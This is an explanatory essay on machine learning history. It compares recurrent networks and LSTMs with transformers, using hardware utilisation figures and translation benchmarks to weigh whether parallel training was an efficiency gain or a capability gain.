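# The transformer's parallel training across sequence positions: efficiency gain or capability gain?

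## How recurrent networks and transformers process a sequence

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by letting each position draw directly on other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some form of it. The transformer replaced the recurrent network, which processes a text in order and stores everything it has processed so far in a fixed-size list of numbers. A computer can train a transformer on all positions of a text at once, but it has to train a recurrent network one position after another. Researchers disagree about whether this advance was a more efficient way to get results that recurrent networks would have reached with more computing, or a way to get results that they would not have reached at all.

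### Predicting the next token

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary; Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 of them for English and German together. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of at least several hundred numbers, and applies a long series of multiplications and additions to the vectors. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them.

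After the words "Snow fell all", a language model assigns some probability *p* to the next word in the sentence, "night". The error at that position is −ln *p*, which is zero if *p* is 1, about 0.7 if *p* is one half, and about 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred. The loss is the average of this error over many positions, and the perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower values are better for both.

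Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For every weight, the training program works out how a small increase would change the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It finds these slopes by backpropagation, which goes through the network's operations in reverse order, from the loss to the input. Each update therefore requires a forward pass and a backward pass.

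### The recurrent network

A recurrent network rests on one formula:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector for the token at position t, and hₜ is the hidden state, the network's record of the text so far. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the simplest version of the function f, in which hₜ = σ(Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ + b). The function multiplies the previous state and the current token's vector each by its own weight matrix, adds the results and a constant vector b, and applies a nonlinear function σ. The matrices are the same at every position. The network predicts the next token from hₜ.

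On the example sentence the computation runs as follows:

- h₁ = f(h₀, "Snow")
- h₂ = f(h₁, "fell")
- h₃ = f(h₂, "all")
- h₄ = f(h₃, "night")

The last line contains h₃, so a chip cannot finish it before finishing the third, no matter how many processors it has. The products Wₓxₜ involve only the tokens, so the chip can compute all four in advance. It can also spread each multiplication by Wₕ over many processors, but the four steps must still run in order.

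The backward pass must also go through the positions one at a time, in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. The state h₃ affects the loss through the prediction at position 3 and through h₄, which the network computes from h₃. The program therefore needs the slope of the loss with respect to h₄ before it can find the slope with respect to h₃. A text of n tokens takes n steps forward and n steps back, and Hanada notes that training time grows in proportion to the length.

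Training on many texts at once partly makes up for a recurrent network's sequential steps. With 64 sentences in a batch, the chip can compute all 64 first steps together, then all 64 second steps. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that long sequences take up a lot of memory, so fewer fit in a batch, and batching helps less for the sequences that need the most steps.

The chain makes learning harder as well as slower. The influence of the first word on the state at position 100 is a product of 99 derivatives, and such products tend to shrink towards zero or grow very large. If they shrink, training has almost no signal connecting a late error to an early word. Hanada puts the useful memory of the simple recurrent network at about ten steps.

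The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, was the standard answer. It adds a second vector, the cell state cₜ, and three gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from hₜ₋₁ and xₜ and then multiplies, component by component, with something else:

- cₜ = forget gate × cₜ₋₁ + input gate × new candidate values
- hₜ = output gate × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate how much new information enters, and the output gate how much of the result passes to the hidden state. Where the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, a component of the cell state passes through the step almost unchanged, and so does its gradient. According to Hanada, a well-trained LSTM can hold information over several hundred steps. The original design had no forget gate; Gers and colleagues added it in 2000, according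 to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015). In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared eight variants over 5,400 runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant improved significantly on the standard design, and the forget gate was one of its two most critical parts.

By 2015 the LSTM was a mature design, and small changes to it no longer improved it much. But its gates don't reduce the number of steps that must be computed in order, because every gate at position 4 takes h₃, the hidden state from position 3, as an input.

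### Self-attention

The transformer has no hidden state that passes from one position to the next. Each position instead produces three vectors from its own token: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another decides how much of the second position's value goes into the first position's output. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

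Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

For the example sentence, the chip first multiplies a matrix of four token vectors by three weight matrices to get Q, K and V, each with four rows. The product QKᵀ is then a 4 × 4 table of scores, one for every pair of words. The chip divides these scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of components in a key, to keep them from getting too large. If the components of queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot products have variance dₖ, and very large scores would make the softmax's gradients almost zero, which would hinder learning.

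The next step is the causal mask. Position 3 has to predict "night", and it could simply copy the answer if it had access to position 4. The program therefore overwrites every score that points to a later word with minus infinity:

| Query from | Snow | fell | all | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | s₁₁ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| fell | s₂₁ | s₂₂ | −∞ | −∞ |
| all | s₃₁ | s₃₂ | s₃₃ | −∞ |
| night | s₄₁ | s₄₂ | s₄₃ | s₄₄ |

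The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so the weights in each row add up to 1, with exact zeros where the mask was. Multiplying this table by V gives four rows of output, each a weighted average of the values at its own and earlier positions. All four outputs come from the same few matrix products. The fourth row uses the key and value of "all" but not the *output* at "all", so both outputs can be computed at the same time. The backward pass also consists of matrix products.

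In each layer, Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Because the attention formula does not depend on word order, they also added a vector encoding position to each token's embedding.

A transformer still computes its layers in sequence, because each layer works on the outputs of the one before. The original had six layers in each of its two halves. The number of sequential steps depends on the depth of the network, not the length of the text. Six transformer layers process 1,000 tokens in six steps, each a handful of matrix products. Six stacked recurrent layers need at least 1,005 steps, because the last state of the top layer depends on a chain of computations through every position and every layer.

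### Training in parallel, generating in sequence

Computing and scoring all four predictions together requires all four words to be available from the start. In training they are, because the program reads the text from a file. The input at position 4 is the real word "night", whatever the model predicted at position 3. In generation, the fourth word doesn't exist until the model has produced it from the first three, so a transformer writes one token at a time, as a recurrent network does.

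*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) timed training and generation for a translation model with 211 million parameters on one of Google's TPU chips. A training step on 32,768 target tokens, with as many source tokens, took 433 milliseconds, or 13.2 microseconds per target token. In generation, each step added one token to each of 1,024 translations and took 47 milliseconds, or 46 microseconds per token. Generating a token took about three and a half times as long as training on one, even though training includes the backward pass and the time for each generation step was spread over all 1,024 translations. The part of the model that processes the source sentence, where all the words are known, took only 1.7 microseconds per token.

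That slowness comes from memory traffic as well as from the need to go in order. At every step the chip has to fetch the keys and values of the text so far from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. Shazeer changed the model so that all heads share one set of keys and values. This cut the memory traffic without changing the number of steps, and the time per step fell from 47 milliseconds to 3.9.

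Current models have the same spare arithmetic capacity. *SimpleTool* (2026), which describes a way to speed up calls from language models to other software, ran eight streams of generation in parallel at an average efficiency of 93 per cent in time per token. Other methods use the spare capacity to generate several tokens of the same text in one step. *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (2025) measured generation time on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips and found that it hardly rose until about 256 tokens were being processed together. Engineers can therefore loosen the standard procedure of generating one token at a time, but they have to guess ahead and correct the guesses, because the right fourth word still depends on the third.

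The transformer's advantage in parallelism applies to training and to reading existing text, such as a user's question. A recurrent network has some advantage in generation, because its state stays the same size while the transformer's store of keys and values grows with every token.

### The 2017 comparison of layer types

Vaswani and colleagues justified their design by comparing layers on three criteria: the amount of arithmetic in a layer, the minimum number of operations that must run one after another, and the longest path a signal must travel between two positions. In the table, n is the length of the sequence, d the length of the vectors, k the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolution covers, and r the size of the neighbourhood in a restricted form of attention. O(·) gives the rate of growth without constant factors.

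| Layer type | Arithmetic per layer | Sequential operations | Maximum path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n²·d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n·d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k·n·d²) | O(1) | O(logₖ(n)) |
| Self-attention (restricted) | O(r·n·d) | O(1) | O(n/r) |

By the first column, self-attention needs fewer operations than recurrence when the number of tokens, n, is smaller than the vector dimension, d. With d = 512, as in the smaller of the 2017 models, and a sentence of 50 tokens, n²·d is about a tenth of n·d². At 512 tokens the two are equal, and at 4,096 tokens self-attention needs eight times as many operations. These figures somewhat understate the work self-attention does, because n²·d leaves out the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values. Shazeer counted those as well and arrived at n·d² per sequence for texts no longer than d. Self-attention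 therefore needs arithmetic of the same order as recurrence on short texts and more on long ones, so the case for the transformer did not rest on doing fewer operations per layer.

The case for self-attention in "Attention Is All You Need" rested on the number of sequential operations and the path length, which is the number of steps a signal takes between two positions. A recurrent layer needs n sequential operations to process n tokens, while a self-attention layer needs a fixed number. For "Snow" to affect the state at "night", three words later, its signal has to pass through three recurrent steps but only one attention step. Between the ends of a 1,000-token text, it takes 999 recurrent steps and still one attention step. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make it easier to learn connections between distant words, a problem that the LSTM's gates had eased. They also noted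 that averaging over many positions blurs detail, and they used several attention heads to counteract this.

Parallel training predates the transformer. Two earlier translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, used convolutions, which compute each position from a window of k neighbours, for all positions at once. A single window does not reach across a sentence, so distant words connect only through a stack of layers. The logarithm in the table's convolutional row applies to windows with gaps that widen from layer to layer; with ordinary windows, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to n/k.

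Translation systems had combined attention with recurrent networks for several years before the transformer. Attention gave these systems some short paths between distant positions, but they still had to process positions one at a time. "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrence, which brought parallel training and short paths together and made later comparisons hard to interpret. When a transformer beats an LSTM, it may have learned from more text in the same number of hours, or it may have learned more from the same text, and the result alone does not distinguish the two. Convolutional networks and recurrent networks with attention each have one property without the full benefit of the other, but they also differ from the transformer in other ways, so they are imperfect controls.

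### Two gains and two kinds of innovation

Measuring throughput, utilisation and loss helps separate the effects. Throughput is the number of training tokens that a system processes per second on given hardware. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model at about 125,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs, with each batch of about 25,000 source and 25,000 target tokens taking 0.4 seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak operations per second that a training run achieves. Parallelism across positions raises utilisation and therefore throughput. Only a comparison of losses at equal numbers of floating-point operations (FLOPs) shows whether the model also learns more from each operation.

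Published training costs often combine the number of operations a network needs with how fully it uses the chip. Vaswani and colleagues estimated training cost in FLOP by multiplying the training time, the number of GPUs and an assumed capacity for each GPU, such as 9.5 trillion operations per second for the Nvidia P100. This measures chip time, so if a network leaves half the chip idle, the idle half still counts towards its FLOP. The 2017 translation results alone therefore cannot show how much of the saving came from keeping the chip busier.

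Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, drew the distinction more carefully. They measured progress as the fall in the FLOP needed to reach a past level of performance, and listed utilisation separately, with cheaper chips and cloud services, as something that lowers the dollar cost. By their measure, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. The research group Epoch AI defines software progress in much the same way, and its *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the switch from LSTMs to transformers as the first example. The ratio of the old compute to the new is usually called the compute-equivalent gain, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines for language models.

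A measure of this kind assumes that the old method can eventually reach the same result. That holds for an *efficiency innovation*, which reduces the resources needed for a result the older method could also reach, but not for a *capability innovation*, which makes possible a result the older method would not reach with any amount of compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines all algorithmic progress into a single quantity of "effective compute" and lists this among its limitations. Some techniques only reduce the compute needed for known tasks, while a new architecture might make new tasks possible and save little compute on the old ones. *GATE* states that the relation between these two effects "remains poorly understood".

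Some results fall between the definitions because the old method could reach them only with more compute than anyone could supply. Hernandez and Brown use the game of Go as an example. Scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the champion program AlphaGo might have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. A brute-force search would also play Go well, given enough time, but they think the astronomical saving relative to brute force may not mean much. In such cases, they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

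Under the strict definition, an efficiency innovation includes any advance whose result the old method could have reached by brute force, so hardly any advance in computing counts as anything else. The strict classification is more useful when it also states how much the old method would have required. Tenfold and billionfold savings are both efficiency gains, but only in the tenfold case could somebody have paid to get the result the old way. For recurrent networks, the requirements include both operations and time. Money buys more chips and so more operations per second, but, as *GATE* notes, parallel hardware can't speed up steps that have to follow one another. A recurrent network might need a feasible number of FLOP and still take too many years to train.

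## The case that the transformer was an efficiency gain

On the efficiency view, the transformer got the same results as recurrent networks with attention, but in less time. The best evidence is a recurrent translation system that Google engineers built within a year of the transformer. It matched the transformer's translation quality with about the same amount of arithmetic, but needed up to twice the chip time because of how chips multiply matrices.

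### What the designers wanted to fix

Vaswani and colleagues opened their paper by complaining that recurrent networks were slow. Other researchers had made these networks more efficient, they wrote, but the "fundamental constraint of sequential computation" remained. They proposed keeping the attention that translation systems already used and dropping the recurrence.

Uszkoreit (2017) reported in *Transformer*, a Google blog post from that August, that the new network translated better, needed less computation to train, and suited modern hardware much better, so training ran up to ten times as fast. That figure combines the reduction in operations with the increase in operations per second. Jakob Uszkoreit, who had proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, has since recalled that he expected it to be more efficient and, as a result, more effective.

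Noam Shazeer, another of the inventors, had worked with LSTMs and found them frustrating, mostly for computational reasons. In an interview, The Batch's *AI Transformed*, he explained that current hardware does arithmetic much faster than it moves data. A chip that multiplies a single vector by a weight matrix spends 99 per cent of its time reading the matrix from memory. To use the chip efficiently, an LSTM has to process many examples together, but their intermediate results then fill the memory and limit both the size of the model and the length of the texts. The transformer avoids this by processing a whole sequence at once. Shazeer summed up the efficiency view at a 2024 panel that Nvidia hosted, where he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. The industrial revolution could have run on steam, he thought, "but it would just have been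 a pain".

Not all of the inventors' recollections support this view. At the same panel, Llion Jones said that the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and to their surprise it got better. He was describing an improvement in the model's results, not the speedup that removing parts can bring. Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*, credited the transformer with both better information flow along the sequence and running at the speed of matrix multiplication. Only the second concerns hardware. The inventors clearly set out to remove a speed bottleneck, but they may also have improved the model in other ways.

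### How one chip spends its time

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units and keeps the network's weights in memory beside the chip. Google's TPUs and newer GPUs also have matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The chip has to fetch a weight from memory before any of these units can use it, and the memory's bandwidth limits how many bytes it can fetch per second. The chip's peak operations per second divided by this bandwidth is the number of operations it must perform per byte fetched to stay busy. If a program performs fewer, the arithmetic units wait for data.

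Large matrix products keep a chip busy. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N³ operations on about N² numbers, so the work per number grows with N. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer told the podcaster Patel that deep learning took off roughly because networks can consist of such products.

At each position in a text, an LSTM layer with a state of 1,024 numbers multiplies the previous state by four matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 weights, one for each of the three gates and one for the candidate values, or about 4.2 million weights in total. With a batch of 64 texts, the chip uses each weight 64 times per read, once for each text. It can't process the next position until it has computed the states from this one, so it has to read the same weights again unless it can keep them in on-chip memory.

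A transformer layer of the same width can process every position at once during training. If the 64 texts are 1,024 tokens long, the chip uses each weight 65,536 times per read from memory.

Each use takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The table below compares the two layers with Nvidia's P100, the chip that Vaswani and colleagues used, and the H100, which came out in 2022. It assumes four-byte numbers on the P100 and two-byte numbers on the H100.

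| | P100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 9.5 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 0.73 trillion | 3.35 trillion |
| Operations per byte needed to stay busy | 13 | 295 |
| LSTM step, 64 texts | 32 | 64 |
| Transformer layer, 64 texts of 1,024 tokens | 32,768 | 65,536 |

On the H100, the LSTM performs 64 operations per byte, but the chip needs 295 to reach peak speed, so the LSTM can reach at most 22 per cent of that speed. The transformer is far above the threshold. The last two rows count only the weights, which overstates the transformer's operations per byte, because the chip must also read the token vectors and write the results. With those included, multiplying by one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix performs about 500 operations per byte on the H100, which is still above the threshold.

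In the P100 column, the LSTM performs 32 operations per byte, more than the 13 needed to keep memory bandwidth from limiting the chip. At this batch size, the usual explanation, the time spent reading weights from memory, can't explain why recurrent networks trained slowly in 2017.

Part of the explanation is the delay between operations. The CPU has to launch each operation on the GPU, which typically takes a few microseconds, and the GPU has to finish one position before it starts the next. The P100 needs at least 57 microseconds for the 537 million arithmetic operations in one LSTM step's matrix products, and the small operations that apply the gates then require several more launches. Matrices with only 64 rows also tend to leave some of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

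These losses grow as chips get faster. The H100 can do the arithmetic for one step in about half a microsecond, but it takes 2.5 microseconds to read the weights and perhaps 5 to launch the operation. Over 1,024 positions, this adds up to 0.6 milliseconds of arithmetic, 2.6 of reading and about 5 of launching, though some of these can overlap. A transformer can do the same number of operations, 550 billion, in a single matrix product, which takes one launch and about 0.6 milliseconds.

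An engineer can raise the LSTM's operations per byte by adding texts to the batch. Reaching the threshold on an H100 would take about 300 texts, or about 460 if the bytes include the states that the chip reads and writes. Larger batches create the memory problem that Shazeer described, because the training program has to store intermediate results for every position of every text until the backward pass. A transformer layer passes the threshold with a single text of 1,024 tokens.

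### Attempts to speed up the LSTM

Engineers reduced these losses partly by using one large multiplication to compute in advance the products that involve only the tokens. If the token vectors are as wide as the state, this covers half of the layer's matrix arithmetic. Even if that half took no time, the layer would run at most twice as fast.

Persistent kernels, which researchers at Baidu introduced in 2016, avoid rereading the weights and relaunching kernels at every position. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU. Normally it ends after each operation, and the chip loses whatever was in its registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units. A persistent kernel keeps running through all positions with the recurrent weights in its registers, so the GPU reads the weights only once and needs only one launch. This works only if the weights fit in the registers, which hold about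 14 million bytes on the P100. In two-byte numbers, the recurrent weights of a 1,024-wide LSTM take up 8.4 million bytes and fit, but those of a 2,048-wide LSTM take up 34 million and do not. The processors must also still exchange their results after every position and wait for the slowest.

Neither remedy changes what the LSTM computes. The trained network would be the same apart from rounding, which supports the efficiency view because it means part of the LSTM's handicap was an engineering problem. Simple recurrent units, introduced in 2017, do change the network. They multiply the previous state component by component instead of by a matrix. All the large matrix products then depend only on the layer's inputs, so the chip can compute them for every position at once, and only small operations have to run in sequence. But within a layer, one component of the state can no longer influence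 another from one position to the next. Later recurrent networks computed the sequential operations in parallel too.

### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On eight P100 GPUs, the base model trained for 12 hours and the big model for 3.5 days. The main competing system was GNMT, Google's own recurrent translation model, which has eight LSTM layers in its encoder and eight in its decoder, with attention between the two.

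| System | German BLEU | German training FLOP | French BLEU | French training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German, the big transformer scored 3.8 points more than GNMT with the same estimated training compute, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The base model beat even the GNMT ensemble with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that the transformer learned more from each operation, which counts against the view that it was purely a gain in hardware efficiency.

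But these FLOP figures are calculated from chip time and an assumed chip speed, not from the operations that the networks performed. The big transformer trained for 3.5 days on 8 P100 chips, each assumed to run at 9.5 trillion operations per second, which gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. GNMT has the same figure, but it trained on Nvidia's older K80 chips, which were assumed to run at 2.8 trillion operations per second. Its figure therefore represents about 95 chip-days on K80s, compared with the transformer's 28 on P100s.

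The transformer's training operations can be roughly counted directly. In his 2025 keynote, Shazeer put training at six operations per weight per token. The big model had 213 million weights and trained on 300,000 batches, each with about 25,000 tokens per language. Since each half of the network processes only one of the languages, the total is about 213 million × 25,000 × 300,000 × 6, or 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is 42 per cent of the published figure. If GNMT's chips were less busy than this, as the mechanism above would suggest, GNMT performed fewer operations than the transformer, and some of the 3.8 points came from the transformer's extra arithmetic in the same chip time.

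The two systems also differed in ways unrelated to recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of the right answer, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. When they varied the base model, removing label smoothing lowered the score by 0.5 BLEU, removing dropout lowered it by 1.2, and using one attention head instead of eight lowered it by 0.9. A recurrent translator can use all of these techniques.

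### A recurrent translator with the transformer's techniques

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tried to separate the transformer's architecture from the techniques that came with it. They built RNMT+ from GNMT, with six LSTM layers that read the source sentence in both directions and eight that write the translation. They gave it several attention heads between the two halves, label smoothing, and layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values in a steady range. They also switched to synchronous training, in which all chips finish a batch before the weights change.

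The team had no obvious reason to handicap the transformer, since it included two of the model's inventors, Jones and Niki Parmar. The big transformer in the comparison had 375 million weights, more than the 2017 version and close to RNMT+'s 379 million. All systems ran in the same software on P100s, with 16 chips for each transformer and 32 for each of the others.

| System | French BLEU | German BLEU | Hours to train, French | Hours to train, German | Sentence pairs per second per chip | Forward operations per pair |
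|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 39.49 | 25.01 | 438 | 20 | 80 | 15.7 billion |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 27.26 | 90 | 17 | 160 | 6.2 billion |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 120 | 48 | 50 | 31.2 billion |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 28.1 billion |

RNMT+ scored slightly higher than the big transformer on both languages. The margins are small, and the published spreads measure fluctuation within one training run, not differences between repeated runs, so the result is better read as a tie. Chen and colleagues report slightly lower transformer scores than those of 2017 because they averaged over many evaluations and left out some post-processing, but they treated RNMT+ the same way. For German, the best GNMT score they could cite was 24.67. RNMT+ closed almost all of the gap between GNMT and the transformer while still using the LSTM.

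The same data can separate operations per second from quality per operation. Multiplying sentence pairs per second by operations per pair gives 1.56 trillion forward operations per second on each chip for the big transformer and 0.84 trillion for RNMT+. The transformer therefore did about 1.9 times as much arithmetic per second on each P100. Chen and colleagues counted the operations for sentences of 50 tokens, so the absolute numbers are rough, but the ratio should hold approximately for other short sentences. RNMT+ also ran on twice as many chips, and coordinating them may have slowed each one a little.

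The total arithmetic also depends on the number of passes through the data. RNMT+ made 8.5 passes through the 36.3 million French sentence pairs, and the big transformer made 8.3. By this count, RNMT+ needed about 8 per cent fewer operations than the transformer for French and about 18 per cent fewer for German. It used more chip-hours, however, with 3,840 against the transformer's 1,920 for French and 1,280 against 768 for German.

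At this scale, then, a well-trained LSTM needed 1.7 to 2 times as much chip time as the transformer, but no more operations. That gap is much smaller than the tenfold speed-up in Uszkoreit's announcement, which compared the transformer with systems that lacked its training techniques. The LSTM also took no longer to train, because Chen and colleagues made up for the slower chips by using more of them. That might not work for training runs thousands of times larger.

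Part of the recurrent system's recovery came from the transformer paper, which introduced the multi-head attention used in RNMT+. An opponent of the efficiency view can therefore object that RNMT+ is not really the older method. When Chen and colleagues removed techniques one at a time, the French score fell from 41.00 to 40.44 without multi-head attention, 40.33 without label smoothing and 39.68 without synchronous training. Without layer normalisation, training broke down for both architectures. But the efficiency view is about computing all positions in parallel, and none of these techniques depends on that.

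The bigger limitation is that RNMT+ contains attention. It can access any word of the source sentence directly while generating the translation, so its success is weak evidence about a recurrent network that has to keep everything in its state. Translation also usually involves short texts, and a test on sentences of around 50 tokens would hardly reveal an advantage that self-attention has in texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

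Chen and colleagues also combined halves of the two systems. A transformer for reading the source with an LSTM for writing the translation scored 41.12 on French, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. Self-attention seems to have been somewhat better at representing a complete text, and the LSTM at producing a new one word by word. Producing text is closer to what a language model does, so in 2018, for sentences of this length, there was no sign that recurrence was the weaker design for that job. The best French score, 41.67, came from placing transformer layers on top of recurrent ones.

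### The hardware lottery

If the LSTM could match the transformer operation for operation, its disappearance needs an explanation. Hooker (2020) offers a general one in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her examples predate the contest between LSTMs and transformers. The main one is the deep neural network. Most of its components existed by the end of the 1980s, but the general-purpose processors of the time were bad at the matrix products it needs. Deep networks gained recognition only after researchers began training them on graphics chips developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

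The same argument applies to recurrence. On a machine that performs one operation at a time, handling the words together is no faster than handling them in order, and self-attention has the extra work of comparing every pair of words. The transformer's speed advantage appeared once chips had thousands of arithmetic units to keep busy. Patel asked Shazeer and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, what AI would look like if memory had become cheap instead of arithmetic. Dean answered that models would do far more lookups in very large memories.

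Hooker also argues that the lottery reinforces itself. A new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers optimise for methods that already have customers. She cites capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. The rise from 13 to 295 operations per byte between the P100 and the H100 fits this pattern, since most of it comes from matrix units built for neural networks. When an LSTM processed 64 texts at once, a P100's memory could supply data as fast as its arithmetic units used it, but an H100's can't. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that with hardware optimised for transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds, even if these would be better in the long run.

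"Lottery" may be too strong a word for what happened to recurrence, because it suggests that the outcome could have been different. Manufacturers built chips with many arithmetic units partly for the video game market, but also because by the mid-2000s they could no longer make a single processor much faster each year and had to add more of them. On any such machine, a calculation whose steps depend on one another will leave processors idle. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

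ConvS2S is harder to explain by the hardware lottery. It trains on all positions at once, as the transformer does, and in the comparison by Chen and colleagues it did about 1.5 times as much arithmetic on each P100 as RNMT+, an LSTM model. If suiting the hardware had been enough, ConvS2S should have beaten RNMT+, but it scored 25.01 on German, 3.5 points lower. It had fewer weights and Chen and colleagues put less work into tuning it, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. ConvS2S also translated worse than the transformer, so the speed of parallel training can't be the whole reason that self-attention won.

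## The case that the transformer was a capability gain

On the capability view, the LSTM would have fallen behind the transformer even if it had trained as fast, because its memory is more limited. A transformer can draw on any earlier token when it predicts the next one. A recurrent network such as the LSTM has only a fixed-size state, so it has to compress the text it has processed and loses some of it. A faster chip would let the network process more text per second, but each text would still have to fit into the same state.

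### How much a fixed state can hold

Suppose a network has to read a string of three letters, each A or B, and then write it out. There are eight such strings. A two-bit state can take only four values, so if the network's state has two bits, some of the eight strings must leave it in the same state. The network then writes the same answer for those strings, so it can copy at most four of the eight correctly. With four letters there are sixteen strings, and it can still copy at most four.

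A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ values, and a vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ strings of length L. A network with a fixed-size state can therefore copy at most a fraction 2ᵇ/Dᴸ of random strings correctly. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove this in *Repeat After Me* (2024) for every such model, including the LSTM and newer recurrent designs. The limit holds however many weights the network has and however long it spends on each update, so neither more training nor a faster chip can remove it.

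Short texts are well below the limit. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, so by this count Jelassi and colleagues put the state's capacity at 2,000 tokens or more. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token. A language model with a loss of 3 nats per token needs about 4.3 bits per token to record a text exactly, and at that rate the same state could in principle hold about 7,400 tokens. No network uses its state that efficiently, but the counting argument alone doesn't rule out an LSTM storing a page of text.

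Jelassi and colleagues also show how a two-layer transformer can copy strings much longer than the width of its vectors. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same run of tokens in the original, and writes the token that follows. For example, if it is copying "qrdmkdr" and has written "qrd", it finds "rd" in the original and writes "m". The method can fail if the same run occurs twice. In a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of D, the probability that a run of n tokens repeats is less than L²/Dⁿ, which is under 1 per cent for 300 letters and runs of five. Longer runs need wider vectors, but the width has to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

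The counting argument also applies to the transformer. Any device that copies arbitrary strings needs memory in proportion to their length, and the transformer has this memory because its store of keys and values grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that their transformer uses close to the minimum. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer gains memory without any change to its weights.

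### How LSTM language models used long texts

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how much preceding text LSTM language models used. They trained one model on newspaper articles and another on Wikipedia, then varied how many tokens before the predicted word each model could see. Removing all but the last 150 tokens in newspaper articles, or the last 250 in Wikipedia articles, raised perplexity by only about 1 per cent.

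Even within this range, the LSTM kept little detail. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on its predictions, but replacing them with words from elsewhere made the predictions worse. The state seems to have recorded roughly what the distant text was about but not how it was worded. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that when a word's only earlier occurrence was more than 50 tokens back, replacing that occurrence with a different word did not make the LSTM worse at predicting the word, so the LSTM had not been copying it. The LSTM copied such words much better with a cache, a separate store of earlier words and the states in which they occurred.

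Changing the LSTM's size or the number of steps that gradients travelled back in training altered its perplexity but not the range of text it used. This supports the capability view, since a limit that doesn't change with model size is hard to remove with more compute. But the training sets had only 0.9 million and 2.1 million tokens, and a network may need much more text to learn connections between distant words.

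*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same 23 billion tokens of web pages, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but could not match them on later tokens. Near the start, neither network has much earlier text to draw on, so the LSTMs were evidently just as good at predicting from a few words and fell behind only when there was more to remember.

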